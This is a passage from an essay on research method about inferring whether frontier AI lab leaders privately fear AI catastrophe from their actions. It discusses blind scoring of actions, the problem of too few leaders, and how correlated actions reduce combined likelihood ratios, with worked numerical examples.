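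It also would not directly produce likelihood ratios, because both groups would include people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't. To estimate a ratio, researchers would need some people whose beliefs they already knew. They might ask several hundred wealthy technologists in confidence what they believe about AI risk, with permission to link the answers to their donations. People have less reason to distort an answer that nobody will publish, though some still would.

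### Scoring actions without knowing who took them

Someone who has read Altman's early warnings about AI will easily see his gas masks as a precaution against AI. The people who score the leaders' actions should therefore not know what each leader has said.

One researcher could collect the records and remove names, employers and all statements about AI. Two others could then score each action independently, using written rules, and report how often they agreed. Cheng and colleagues published a data collection manual with their study, and researchers studying AI leaders could publish one before scoring began. It would list which charities count as AI safety groups and which laws count as safety laws, so that nobody could adjust the lists after seeing who gave what.

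Removing names would not always be enough, because anyone who follows the industry would recognise Musk's 2015 gift from its size and date. Stating amounts as a share of the person's wealth and leaving out exact dates would help. Choosing actions that need no interpretation would help even more. For example, coders don't need to use their own judgement to apply the 67% test for options or to calculate the percentage of a foundation's grants that went to a fixed list of recipients.

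### Too few leaders

A list of every past and present founder, chief executive and chief scientist of a frontier lab might have about 40 names. Suppose 5% of the comparison group gave large sums to AI safety, and 4 of the 40 leaders, or 10%, did the same. Even if leaders were no more likely to give than the comparison group, 4 or more of them would do so about 14% of the time. With 400 leaders, a rate at least twice the comparison group's would occur by chance less than 0.01% of the time.

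Even 40 overstates the amount of evidence, because leaders at the same lab influence each other, as Anthropic's founders presumably did when they made their joint pledge.

Staff are far more numerous than leaders. Cheng and colleagues found 400 people by looking below the top of each firm, and Anthropic alone has thousands of employees. Federal records of political donations name the donor's employer, so researchers could compare how often staff at frontier labs and engineers at other technology companies give to candidates who support AI safety laws. They would have to account for employers' lobbying and the staff's general politics, and the results would be only indirect evidence about leaders.

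### Why several actions may count as one

Because there are so few leaders, an observer might instead collect many actions by each of them. But one trait can explain several of those actions.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 executives believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and the other 800 do not. An observer learns that one executive has stockpiled food, bought remote land and moved some of his money abroad. Suppose 60% of believers do each of these things, and 30% of the others, so each action has a likelihood ratio of 2. How much the three show together depends on why people do them:

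| Why people act | Believers who do all three | Others who do all three | Combined ratio | Chance that he is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has its own separate causes | 43 | 22 | 8 | 67% |
| Generally anxious people do all three, and nobody else does any | 120 | 240 | 2 | 33% |

If the causes are separate, only 21.6% of believers (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 2.7% of the others do all three, which gives the ratio of 8. If general anxiety explains all three actions, the same 360 people do all of them, and an observer who knows that the executive has stockpiled food learns nothing more about the executive's beliefs from the land and the foreign account.

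Real traits determine actions less strongly than this, but they still limit how much the actions can reveal about beliefs. Suppose 60% of believers and 30% of others are anxious, and that anxious people take each action 90% of the time and calm people 10% of the time. Believers are then about 1.7 times as likely as others to take any one action, and about twice as likely to take three given actions. Thirty actions would not raise the ratio further, because they could only show that the person is anxious, and anxiety is only twice as common among believers as among others.

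Generosity could play the same part in Amodei's gifts and pledges, so they should not count as separate signs that he fears AI.

Data on a comparison group would show how often people who take one action also take another. In Malmendier and Tate's 2005 study, the correlation between failing the 67% test and holding an option to the end was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between failing the 67% test and habitually buying shares was only 0.06. Measures this weakly correlated can't duplicate much of each other's evidence, but they may not measure the same belief either. According to a comparison of seven measures of overconfidence, cited by Bayat and colleagues, the seven did not measure the same belief.

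Judgements of character overlap more. In the interview data that Kaplan and colleagues used, four factors accounted for 54% of the variation in 28 ratings, and the strongest factor was associated with higher ratings on all 28. This may be because able people tend to be good at many things, or because an interviewer who is impressed by one answer rates the others generously. A coder who decides early that a leader is frightened could similarly read fear into the leader's other actions, so each coder should score only one kind of action.

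A second action adds the most evidence that a leader is worried about AI when few of the unworried people who might take the first would also take the second. One unworried person might fund safety research because a friend runs the institute, and another might give up equity out of anger at an employer, but very few would do both.
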